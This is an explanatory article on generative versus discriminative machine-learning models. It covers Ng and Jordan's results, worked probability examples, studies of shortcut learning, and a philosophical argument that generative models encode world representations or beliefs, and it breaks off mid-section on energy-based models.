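# Generative and Discriminative Models and Whether Generative Models Represent the World

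## Generative models, discriminative models and the argument about inner representation

In machine learning, a generative model describes the distribution of data, including which inputs occur, how often, and usually with which labels. It can therefore generate new data. A discriminative model predicts the label of a given input, or the probability of each possible label, but does not estimate how often that input occurs. Either kind of model can be used to filter spam, but only a generative model could also produce new examples of it.

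The distinction between generative and discriminative models comes from statistics, where it mainly concerns which probabilities to estimate, but it is now also used in philosophy. Some researchers hold that a system cannot produce convincing data unless it has an internal representation of whatever produces such data in the world. Some philosophers hold that internal representations of the right sort amount to beliefs and desires. Together these views imply that a good enough generator of text or images has beliefs, because it could not generate convincing data without them.

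### The two definitions

Here x stands for an input, such as an email, and y for its label, such as "spam". The joint probability P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. The conditional probability P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the probability of y among only the cases where the input is x.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defines a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability P(x, y) of input x and label y, uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(y|x), and picks the most probable label. A discriminative classifier learns P(y|x) directly, or learns a mapping from inputs to labels without using probabilities. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) makes the same distinction. The usual textbook examples are naive Bayes, which is generative, and logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart,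 and *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still uses this criterion to classify them. When the data have no labels, a model can only learn P(x), and such a model is also called generative.

Vision scientists use "generative" and "discriminative" more loosely. The Simons Foundation's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision*, a 2021 account of a debate among them, describes discriminative models as usually fast, with signals passing one way from the eye inward, and generative models as usually slow, with predictions sent back down. Speed and signal direction are not part of the statistical definition.

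### A worked example

Suppose a mailbox holds 100 emails, 40 of them spam. The word "prize" occurs in 20 of the spam emails and in 3 of the other 60. The only input is whether an email contains "prize". Dividing the counts by 100 gives four joint probabilities, shown here with their totals in the margins.

| | "prize" | no "prize" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| not spam | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
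| total | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the whole generative model. To use it as a spam filter on an email that contains "prize", we need only the first column. It holds 0.23 of all mail, and the spam in it makes up 0.20 of all mail, so P(spam|prize) = 0.20/0.23 = 20/23, or about 0.87. For an email without the word, the second column gives P(spam|no prize) = 0.20/0.77 = 20/77, or about 0.26.

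Bayes' rule reaches the same answers from different ingredients:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(y) is the prior, the probability of the label before anyone looks at the email, which is 0.40 for spam. P(x|y) is the likelihood, the probability that a spam email contains "prize", which is 20/40 or 0.50. Their product is the joint probability, 0.20, and dividing it by P(x) = 0.23 gives the posterior, 20/23. So a person who knows how often "prize" appears in spam, and how common spam and the word are overall, can calculate how likely an email containing "prize" is to be spam.

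A discriminative model of the same mailbox needs only the two numbers 20/23 and 20/77. A cruder one is the rule "flag every email that contains 'prize'". This rule makes 23 mistakes in 100 emails because it flags 3 innocent emails and lets 20 spam emails through. The generative model makes the same 23 mistakes if it picks the likelier label each time.

The joint probabilities determine both conditional ones, as the divisions above show, but P(y|x) alone does not determine the joint probabilities. For example, a second mailbox might contain 146 emails. "Prize" occurs in 69 of them, of which 60 are spam, and 20 of the 77 without the word are spam. The probability of spam is the same as before, 60/69 (or 20/23) with the word and 20/77 without it. But the joint probabilities are now about 0.41 for spam with "prize", 0.14 for spam without it, 0.06 for other mail with "prize" and 0.39 for the rest.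 Spam makes up 55 per cent of the mail, up from 40. The same discriminative model fits both mailboxes perfectly because it does not include P(x), the frequency of the word, which is needed to calculate the joint probabilities from P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x).

Generating emails requires that missing quantity. A program that has the joint probabilities can make a new email by choosing "spam" with probability 0.40, then including "prize" with probability 0.50 if the email is spam and 0.05 (3 in 60) if it is not. Over many repetitions, the generated emails will approximately match the proportions of the first mailbox. A program that has only the probabilities 20/23 and 20/77 can't do this, because they don't determine how often "prize" should appear.

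A generative model provides extra information, but it usually needs further computation before it can classify anything. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) call this step inverting the model. A discriminative model avoids it because training directly targets P(y|x), the quantity needed for classification. In the mailbox example, inversion takes one division. For a photograph, the divisor P(x) would be a sum over every scene that might have produced the picture.

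The example also makes generation look easier than it is, because its output is a pair of facts rather than a readable email. A model of whole emails needs a probability for every possible sequence of words. There are far too many sequences to estimate these probabilities by counting, so we use neural networks to estimate them.

### Networks, latent variables and probes

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes activations as temporary states that belong to one computation, and weights as more permanent and holding what the network has learned. The weights start out random.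 Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times. The choice of loss largely determines the kind of model, since penalising wrong labels gives a discriminative model, while penalising the network for assigning low probability to real data gives a generative one. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate generative training with the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Training adjusts the weights so that the network, given the sentence up to "in its own", assigns a higher probability to "way".

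A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps explain what is observed. In the mailbox, the label would become a latent variable if someone deleted all the labels. Peters and colleagues give a richer example, in which a graphics program draws a bear from settings for whether it is real or a toy, how big it is and how far away it stands. A viewer sees only the image and has to infer the size and distance, which are latent variables. The viewer may remain uncertain about them, since a small bear close by can look much like a large one further away. The latent variables in a model need not match the settings that produced the data. A program that stored the position of every corner on the bear's surface, with no setting for size, could draw exactly the same images.

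A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's activations. To test whether an image network detects cats, they run many pictures through it, record the activations, and label each picture "cat" or "no cat". They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone and test it on new pictures. If the probe is nearly always right, Goldstein and Levinstein argue, the activations at least carry information about the presence of cats. The probe is a discriminative model, with the activations as x and the label as y. Its success does not show whether the network uses that information, so researchers often alter the activations and check whether the network's output changes to match.

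### The argument in four premises

The argument from these definitions to beliefs and desires is a reconstruction. Its parts come from machine learning, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and no single author sets it out in this form.

1. Generating data well requires encoding what produces them, whereas sorting data does not.
2. What a system encodes in this way is a representation of the world.
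3. Representations that guide behaviour in the right way are beliefs, or desires if they set targets.
4. These states are real features of the system.

If all four premises hold, then a system that generates data well, and whose representations guide its behaviour in the right way, really has beliefs. If some of those representations set targets, it also has desires. "Representation" is used fairly strictly here to mean a state inside a system that stands for something, that can be wrong about it, and that the system uses accordingly. Only the first premise mentions generating, so the rest of the argument would also apply to a classifier, if a classifier turned out to encode as much.

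Prominent figures at OpenAI have argued that generating data forces a system to encode the sources of that data. *Generative models*, a 2016 OpenAI post, bases this argument on compression. A collection of 1.2 million images takes up about 200 gigabytes, while the weights of a typical network at the time took up about 100 megabytes, some two thousand times less. Because the network is too small to store the images, the post concludes, it is "forced to discover and efficiently internalize the essence of the data". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a bolder claim about language models in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. These models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and Sutskever said that doing this well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For text, that reality includes people, and he thought their thoughts,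 feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction.

Peters and colleagues support the other half of the premise, that sorting has no such requirement. They write that mapping images directly to the variables of interest avoids the need for an explicit model of the world, but they add that a network trained only to classify might still come to capture some of the joint distribution.

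"What produces the data" can mean the statistical pattern the data come from or the causes in the world behind that pattern, and people who accept the premise do not always mean the same one. Philosophers who write about the brain often include causes in the definition of a generative model. Facchin, for example, writes in *Are generative models structural representations?* (2021) that a generative model captures the relations between observable data and their hidden causes. Ng and Jordan's definition does not mention causes, so the table of email probabilities satisfies it without any account of who sends spam or why.

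The fullest defence of the step from encoding to representation comes from work on the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain uses a generative model to constantly predict its sensory signals, and uses the errors to revise its guesses about the world. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, compares such a model to a map. A map's structure mirrors the terrain, and a traveller can use it as a guide, consult it when the terrain is out of sight, and find out that it is wrong. Gładziejewski argues that the brain's generative model has these features and so should count as a representation. Facchin rejects this argument but reports that philosophers of predictive coding commonly take its conclusion for granted.

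Goldstein and Levinstein use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about language models. They take five conditions from leading philosophical theories of representation and argue that the models' activations meet all of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) cites several other works in favor of this view, which argue that activations carry information about meaningful concepts and that this information affects the models' outputs.

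List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state of things to be achieved, or rankings of such states. These definitions come from a long tradition in philosophy and computer science. The third premise needs little further argument if they are right, but philosophers disagree about whether they are. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalists, who look for the inner states that constitute a belief, with dispositionalists, who define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour, and describes the ascription of belief to AI systems as controversial. A dispositionalist would not need the first two premises to conclude that a machine has beliefs, since dispositionalism requires no particular inner structure.

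In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories and find that, under almost all of them, what they call language agents can have beliefs and desires. Language agents are programs built around a language model, with a memory of past events and a routine for making plans. The surrounding program matters to their case because, they say, a language model by itself can neither form memories nor carry out long-term plans. Goldstein and Levinstein, who consider language models by themselves, are more cautious and think it is still open whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act.

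The theory of active inference provides a separate route to desire. On this theory, an agent perceives by revising its predictions and acts by making them come true. In Gładziejewski's example, a person sees a tiger. Their brain predicts that they will not be near a large predator, and they make the prediction true by running away. Such a prediction sets a target much as a desire does. As Facchin describes it, an agent can reduce its prediction error either by changing the prediction to fit the input or by holding the prediction fixed and changing the input.

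The last premise, that such states really exist, is a form of realism, and it separates List from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work he otherwise follows. Dennett holds that a system is an agent by definition if people can usefully predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He takes the success of explanations that treat a system as an agent as evidence that it has the capacities they attribute to it, just as physicists take the success of explanations that appeal to gravity as evidence that gravity exists. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not what the ability consists in.

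## What the two kinds of classifier learn from the same data

If the first premise is right that generating data requires more knowledge of their source than classifying them does, a generative classifier should learn more about its subject than a discriminative classifier trained on the same examples. Both can classify the examples, so researchers can test this by comparing the mistakes the two classifiers make.

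For years most of the field considered the extra learning a waste. In 1998 Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised researchers to solve classification problems directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Ng and Jordan, who quote this advice, described a consensus in 2001 that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable. The mailbox example shows why. The generative model has to estimate three probabilities (the fourth follows because all four add up to 1), while the filter needs only two. A better estimate of how often "prize" occurs does not improve the filter.

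### A matched pair

Ng and Jordan tested the consensus on naive Bayes and logistic regression, which differ in little besides the quantity that training maximises. Naive Bayes, the generative one, assumes that, among emails with the same label, each word occurs independently of the others, so it only has to count how often each word appears in spam and how often in other mail. It then classifies an email by adding up the evidence:

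score = log [P(spam) / P(not spam)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|spam) / P(xᵢ|not spam)]

Here xᵢ indicates whether the i-th word is present, and Σ adds one term for every word in the vocabulary. A positive score means spam. Each word contributes one fixed amount when it is present and another when it is absent, so the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression computes a score of the same form, but it chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable given the emails, regardless of how probable the emails themselves are. The two classifiers therefore choose from the same set of rules and differ only in how they choose.

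With unlimited data, the discriminative classifier finds the rule in this set that makes the fewest mistakes. Ng and Jordan's proof assumes that training minimises mistakes directly. Naive Bayes also picks a rule from this set, so with unlimited data it can match logistic regression but not beat it.

Naive Bayes does worse than logistic regression when its independence assumption is false in a way that changes its classifications. Suppose "winner" appears in exactly the same emails as "prize". "Prize" is ten times as common in spam as in other mail, and naive Bayes counts this factor twice, as if the two words were separate evidence. Suppose also that a third word, "meeting", is twenty times as common in other mail as in spam and is otherwise unrelated to the first two. For an email with all three words, the true odds of spam are 40/60 × 10 × 1/20, or 1 to 3, so the email is probably not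 spam. Naive Bayes calculates 40/60 × 100 × 1/20, or 10 to 3, and flags it. More data won't help, because every count is already correct. Logistic regression can fix the problem by giving "prize" and "winner" half the weight each.

The hybrid in *Discriminative classification with generative features* applies the same remedy by learning a weight for each of naive Bayes's log ratios, instead of fixing every weight at 1 as naive Bayes does. In tests on seven datasets, six of which Ng and Jordan had also used, the hybrid often made fewer mistakes than either of the two methods it combines.

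### Why naive Bayes can need fewer examples

Ng and Jordan's more surprising result is that the number of examples naive Bayes needs to learn accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, n. Naive Bayes separately estimates about 2n proportions, one for each word and label. The chance that a proportion measured on m examples is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m), which shrinks exponentially as m grows. The chance that at least one of the 2n proportions is that far off is at most 2n times this bound. Increasing m in line with the logarithm of n is enough to cancel out the factor of 2n.

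For example, suppose we want every proportion to be within 0.1 of the truth, with at most a 5 per cent chance of failure. The bound requires about 450 examples of each label for a vocabulary of 100 words and about 680 for 10,000 words, so a vocabulary a hundred times larger needs only about 50 per cent more examples.

Accurate proportions do not guarantee accurate labels, since many small errors can add up and push a score across zero. Ng and Jordan therefore assume mainly that a fixed fraction of the features carry some information about the label, so that typical scores grow in proportion to n, the number of features. They also assume that the scores stay far from zero with high probability, which independence between the features would guarantee. Under these conditions naive Bayes gets close to its final error after about log n examples. Logistic regression needs about n examples, and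 in the worst case fewer are not enough.

Together, the two results predict that the generative classifier will do better with few examples, because it is already near its limit, and that the discriminative one will overtake it with many. But naive Bayes gets near its limit quickly because it assumes that the words in an email are independent of one another given its class, which is usually false. If we used it to generate emails, it would produce gibberish. Its advantage over logistic regression on small datasets is therefore poor evidence that it has learned more about how emails are produced.

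A 1975 comparison by the statistician Bradley Efron supports this reading. He found only a modest difference in efficiency between logistic regression and a generative classifier for continuous data. Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's generative classifier also estimated how the features vary together, which requires on the order of n examples. Because it modeled the data more fully, it lost most of the advantage in learning speed.

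### Fifteen datasets and a replication

Ng and Jordan compared the two classifiers on 15 public datasets, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. The tasks included telling handwritten 0s from 1s and predicting whether Boston house prices were above the median. For each training set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits of the data. The error curves mostly followed the theory, but in a few cases logistic regression never caught up. Ng and Jordan attributed most of these exceptions to datasets too small for it to do so.

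Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted six such exceptions among the 15 and repeated the experiments. They found the two regimes in all eight continuous datasets but in only three of the seven discrete ones. They also tried linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and can account for correlations between features. When it accounted for them, the two regimes appeared in six of the eight continuous datasets.

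Xue and Titterington's simulations show when the pattern disappears. When the data satisfied the generative classifier's assumptions, it did best at every sample size. This is compatible with Ng and Jordan's theorem, which allows the two classifiers to have equal error in the limit. When the data were strongly skewed, logistic regression did better with large samples, but there was no convincing sign that the generative classifier approached its limit faster. Xue and Titterington conclude that the choice depends on whether we have more confidence in our model of P(y|x) or in our model of P(x, y). They also doubt that naive Bayes and logistic regression are perfectly matched, since only naive Bayes has to assume independence, and they warn against extending results about this pair to all generative and discriminative classifiers.

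*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to more than two labels and to the loss that people minimise in practice. They also applied both classifiers to features from pre-trained image networks. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting, but they report the two regimes only for networks pre-trained with labels.

### Shortcut learning

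Naive Bayes and logistic regression combine features that someone has already chosen. A neural network forms its own features from pixels or words, so comparing networks tests more directly what each kind of training makes a system learn.

Discriminative networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that go along with the label in the training data but have no reliable connection to it elsewhere. Weng, Pegios and colleagues, who study medical images, give the example of a heart-disease classifier that relies on the presence of a pacemaker. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, a 2026 study, paired target sounds with irrelevant background sounds, such as cars with male speech. Removing the background made the trained classifiers recognise fewer target sounds for four of the five pairs, but made no significant difference for the fifth, dogs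 with a clock.

The standard example in images is Waterbirds, a benchmark whose training pictures mostly show waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. A network can label most of these pictures correctly from the background alone, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain how training leads to this result. Once a network labels the typical pictures correctly and confidently from the background, its loss on them is close to zero. Gradient descent then barely changes the weights in response to these pictures, so the network learns little more about birds from them. The few landbirds over water still produce a large loss, but the network can reduce it by memorising those particular pictures.

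### Classifying with a diffusion or language model

Li and colleagues replaced the discriminative network with a generative one that learns the likelihood P(x|y), and classified inputs using Bayes' rule. They could leave out the divisor P(x), which is hard to calculate for a photograph, because it is the same for every label and doesn't affect which label scores highest.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models. Training adds random noise to a picture, gives the network the noisy picture and the correct label, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the added noise more accurately. A diffusion model has no quick way to calculate P(x|y) exactly, but its average error in predicting the noise is a usable substitute, since a lower error corresponds to a higher probability. To classify a new picture, they add noise to it and have the network predict the noise once with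 the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". They repeat this with 100 samples of noise and choose the label with the lower average error. This makes the method slow, and they call the amount of computation it needs for images "impractically high".

For text they used an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. They put the label in front of the text, so that every prediction depends on it:

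log P(x|y) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁, y)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token. The model processes the text once for each label, and the classifier generally chooses the label that makes the whole text most probable. If the sum were −212 with the label "toxic" and −215 with "not toxic", the comment would be about 20 times as probable under "toxic" (e³ ≈ 20), and the classifier would choose that label unless toxic comments were very rare.

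### Results on five benchmarks

The five benchmarks test classifiers on data that differ from the training data in a known way. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon contains tissue slides, and its test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training slides. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and times, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic. Li and colleagues compared their classifiers with standard discriminative training and three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For each column of the comparison, it shows the best discriminative result, whichever method achieved it. "Shifted data" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon, and accuracy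 on the worst region at a later time for FMoW.

| Benchmark | Shifted data: best discriminative | Shifted data: generative | Ordinary test data: best discriminative | Ordinary test data: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.9 | 79.4 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 68.9 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | 31.8 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

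The generative classifier does better on shifted data in all five rows, but its lead varies widely. It leads by 46.5 percentage points on Waterbirds but only half a point on CelebA, where it does worse on ordinary data. On CivilComments, it scores 3.3 points higher on the worst group but almost 11 points lower on ordinary comments, a trade-off many users would not accept.

The two kinds of classifier also differ in more than their training objective. On images, the diffusion model has 395 million weights and an architecture called a U-Net, while the smallest discriminative network, ResNet-50, has 26 million. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did not close the gap, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the architecture. The diffusion model also works on images compressed by a network that was trained on other pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression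 method fitted only to the benchmark's own images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 per cent. This removed more than a third of the diffusion model's lead, though its accuracy was still far above the discriminative result of 32.9 per cent. On Camelyon, the same change raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8 to 93.8 per cent, so the pre-trained compression does not always help.

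### Why generative training helped

Li and colleagues attribute the results to the training objective. A generative classifier has to predict the whole image, so it can't stop learning once it has found the background. They checked this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each example affected the weights during training. The effect of typical examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model, while in the generative model the effect of both typical and atypical examples stayed roughly constant.

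A second experiment suggests that modelling the whole input does not by itself explain generative classifiers' advantage. Li and colleagues trained three versions of one autoregressive model, with the same architecture and number of weights. The first learned only P(y|x) and reached a worst-group accuracy of 35.7 per cent. The second also learned to predict the text, with the label placed at the end, so it learned P(x) and then P(y|x). It reached 35.4 per cent. The third, with the label at the start, learned P(x|y) and reached 61.4 per cent.

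The second version is important for the first premise. P(x) × P(y|x) equals P(x, y), so this model learned a joint distribution, is generative on Ng and Jordan's definition, and could have written new comments and labelled them. Yet it did no better on the worst group than the model that learned only to predict labels. A plausible explanation is that a network can learn a great deal about text and still use an easy cue to predict the label. When the label comes first, the classifier has to weigh every word of the comment, because every word's probability enters the sum.

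Details unrelated to the generative–discriminative distinction also have a large effect on scores. The first version scored 35.7 per cent, while the ordinary discriminative baseline in the main comparison, which used a different type of Transformer, scored 53.3 per cent. This gap between two discriminative models is more than five times the generative classifier's lead over the best discriminative baseline.

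### Which features a generative classifier favours

Li and colleagues also studied an artificial problem that is simple enough to analyse. The label is +1 or −1. A core feature equals the label plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.15. A spurious feature has the same sign as the label 90 per cent of the time, and over a thousand further features are pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative classifier, gave the spurious feature almost no weight after training on 16 examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative one, needed thousands of examples to stop relying on it.

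We can work out why for the case of plentiful data. Since the features vary independently within each class, linear discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature this is 2/0.0225, or about 89. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its class averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The core feature gets about twenty times the weight because it varies little around its class averages. If its standard deviation rises from 0.15 to 0.6, its weight drops to about 5.6, not much more than the spurious feature's. Li and colleagues also tested this version, and logistic regression beat the generative classifier on both ordinary and shifted data.

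The formula gives more weight to consistent features and does not account for causes. If the backgrounds in a set of bird photographs varied less than the birds, it would give more weight to the backgrounds.

### Pre-trained image generators as classifiers

Large text-to-image models can also classify images without any training on the labels, if researchers use captions in place of labels. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023) reports tests on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Google's Imagen model classified by shape in 99 per cent of its decisions, against an average of 96 per cent for people. Li and colleagues caution that such results may reflect the huge amount of pre-training data, or diffusion models' training on noisy images.

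More recent evidence on backgrounds points the other way. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. Changing the background's texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4 to 72.4 per cent and OpenCLIP's from 97.5 to 90.1. The diffusion classifier also did worse than OpenCLIP, at 59 per cent against 77, when the wrong caption differed from the right one only in a small object next to a large one.

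Fathi and colleagues trace both weaknesses to how the diffusion classifier calculates its score. It adds up the error over the whole image, so a large background or object contributes more than a small one, whatever the caption is about. Modelling the whole image is therefore a disadvantage here, because all of it influences the label. However, the diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at matching attributes to objects. Shown a strawberry next to a banana, a classifier may prefer the caption "a yellow strawberry". On fruit in natural colours, OpenCLIP made this kind of mistake 87 per cent of the time and the diffusion classifier 64 per cent.

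Standard generative training can also leave a classifier poor at telling labels apart. In *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion on pictures of faces with correct descriptions. This training lowers the error for the correct description but does nothing to raise it for a wrong one, so the two errors can remain close together. They then added a discriminative objective, consistent with Vapnik's advice, that penalizes the model when the two errors are too close. Accuracy rose by 4.9 to 16.3 percentage points on four test sets.

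### Text classification with few and many examples

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) returned to Ng and Jordan's question in *Generative or Discriminative?*, using Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine text datasets, with three network sizes and training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full dataset, for a total of 2,835 runs. The classifiers included an ordinary discriminative encoder, an autoregressive model that classifies by Bayes' rule, a text diffusion model, and a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words.

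Whether the two regimes appeared depended on the size of the network. In networks with one layer, all five models did little better than chance on small samples, and only the discriminative encoder improved much with more data. With six layers, both regimes appeared, as the diffusion model led on small samples and the encoder overtook it on large ones. With 12 layers, the autoregressive and diffusion models led on small samples, but the masked language model did best on large ones. Kasa and colleagues call this model "pseudo-generative" because it only approximates the joint distribution. Ng and Jordan's theorem doesn't cover networks like these, so these results don't contradict it.

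Kasa and colleagues also measured how much they could damage the texts before each 12-layer model's score dropped by 10 per cent. The diffusion model tolerated the random deletion of 54.4 per cent of the tokens, the discriminative encoder 51.1 per cent, and the autoregressive model only 37.8 per cent. When random tokens replaced the originals, the figures were 35.6, 32.2 and 28.9 per cent. The autoregressive approach was therefore more fragile than a discriminative model here, although it beat discriminative models on Li and colleagues' worst groups. The two studies test different kinds of change, and a classifier can be robust to one and not the other. Deleting words leaves the relation between topic and label intact, while a worst group reverses a correlation that held in training. The diffusion model's lead may be due to its training, which consists of restoring missing tokens.

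### Learned features and world models

A classifier can learn a feature without relying on it, so the Waterbirds scores alone don't show that the generative classifier learned about birds and the discriminative one learned about water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes discriminative classifiers trained on the ordinary Waterbirds pictures and then tested on pictures with the background removed. Their worst-group accuracy was close to 94 per cent, only slightly below that of classifiers trained on birds without backgrounds. These networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight when it was present. Retraining only the last layer, which combines the features into a label, recovered much of the lost accuracy on the original pictures.

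*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a training method designed to protect the worst group. Most of the method's benefit came from weighting features better in the last layer, and ordinary training had learned features of about the same quality. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the retrained classifiers remained susceptible to shortcuts. Still, a discriminative network with a low worst-group score may have learned the relevant feature, so a generative network's higher score doesn't show that only generative training could teach it.

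A good score also doesn't show that the generative network models its data well. On CelebA, Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier was already 90 per cent accurate, averaged over the two labels, when the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. They also describe altering a good generative classifier for two equally common labels so that, 99 times out of 100, it generates television static whatever the label. The static adds the same amount to a picture's probability under both labels, so the altered model classifies every picture exactly as before, although it is now a terrible model of photographs. In practice, accurate classification and good modelling tend to go together, since the diffusion model's accuracy rose as its error on new pictures fell.

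A world model requires still more, namely internal representations of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. A classifier could label every bird correctly on every background by responding to the shapes of beaks and feet, without representing a bird as something that could fly away from the water. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds can't distinguish this classifier from one that does represent birds that way, so researchers also have to examine the networks' activations.

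## Systems that are hard to place on either side

The CivilComments experiment included a model that was generative by Ng and Jordan's definition, but this did not improve its performance on the worst group. Calling a system generative can therefore be less informative than it seems. The word has at least four meanings, and many current systems fit only some of them.

### Four meanings of "generative"

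In statistics, "generative" describes a model of P(x) or P(x, y). It can also describe a training objective that requires the model to account for the inputs and not only their labels. A narrower usage implies that the model has latent variables. In "generative AI", the word usually means only that a system can produce new text, pictures or sound.

Naive Bayes fits all four meanings of "generative", at least when the label is missing and serves as a latent variable. Because this textbook example fits them all, readers can easily overlook that a model can fit some meanings and not others.

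The blog post *A Cleaner Way to Categorize Probabilistic Models* objects that people now call any model generative if it isn't discriminative, even if it specifies neither a distribution nor a way to sample. It proposes the terms "distribution modeling" for P(x) and "conditional modeling" for P(y|x), and treats latent variables and sampling as separate questions. Its table still lists naive Bayes as conditional "or" distributional, because people mostly use it to classify.

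### Language models as repeated classification

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If each word is one token, the probability of the sentence "dogs chase cats" is

P(dogs, chase, cats) = P(dogs) × P(chase | dogs) × P(cats | dogs, chase)

If the three factors were 0.001, 0.02 and 0.3, the sentence would have a probability of 0.000006. Multiplying the factors this way follows the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over sequences. A real model also predicts where the text ends, which adds one more factor.

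Each factor, the probability of a token given the tokens before it, is the output of a classifier. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that this step is logistic regression with many classes. So the textbook discriminative model, applied once per token, yields a generative model of text. This works because each token serves as the label once before becoming part of the input, so the whole text is modelled, whereas a spam filter predicts only the label and not the email itself.

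*Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that the left-to-right product is only one way to factorise the joint distribution. If all the probabilities are exact, P(cats) × P(chase | cats) × P(dogs | chase, cats) gives "dogs chase cats" the same probability as the left-to-right product does. The factorisation is therefore not a theory of how anyone came to write the sentence, even though writers usually begin at the beginning.

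An autoregressive language model contains no latent variables in the statistical sense. Its activations are fixed calculations from the preceding words and have no probabilities of their own. Researchers sometimes call activations "latents", as *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does, so saying that a language model has latents may mean only that it has hidden layers.

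Whether a masked language model counts as generative depends on how its classifications fit together. BERT learns to fill in about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text from the rest. Each prediction is again a classification over the vocabulary, but BERT treats the hidden tokens as independent of one another given the visible ones, and its predictions don't multiply into the probability of a whole text. After training, people normally discard its output layer and use its activations for other tasks. Yet Dai and Du show that if the proportion of hidden tokens varies over the full range during training and the loss is suitably weighted, the same objective becomes that of a text diffusion model, which gives a bound on the likelihood.

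### Rereading a classifier as an energy function

An energy-based model gives each possible input a number, its energy, and lower energy means higher probability:

P(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum (or integral) of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For pictures, there are far too many possible inputs to calculate Z.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, noticed that an ordinary classifier already supplies such a function. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of label y. The classifier uses the logits only to calculate

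P(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

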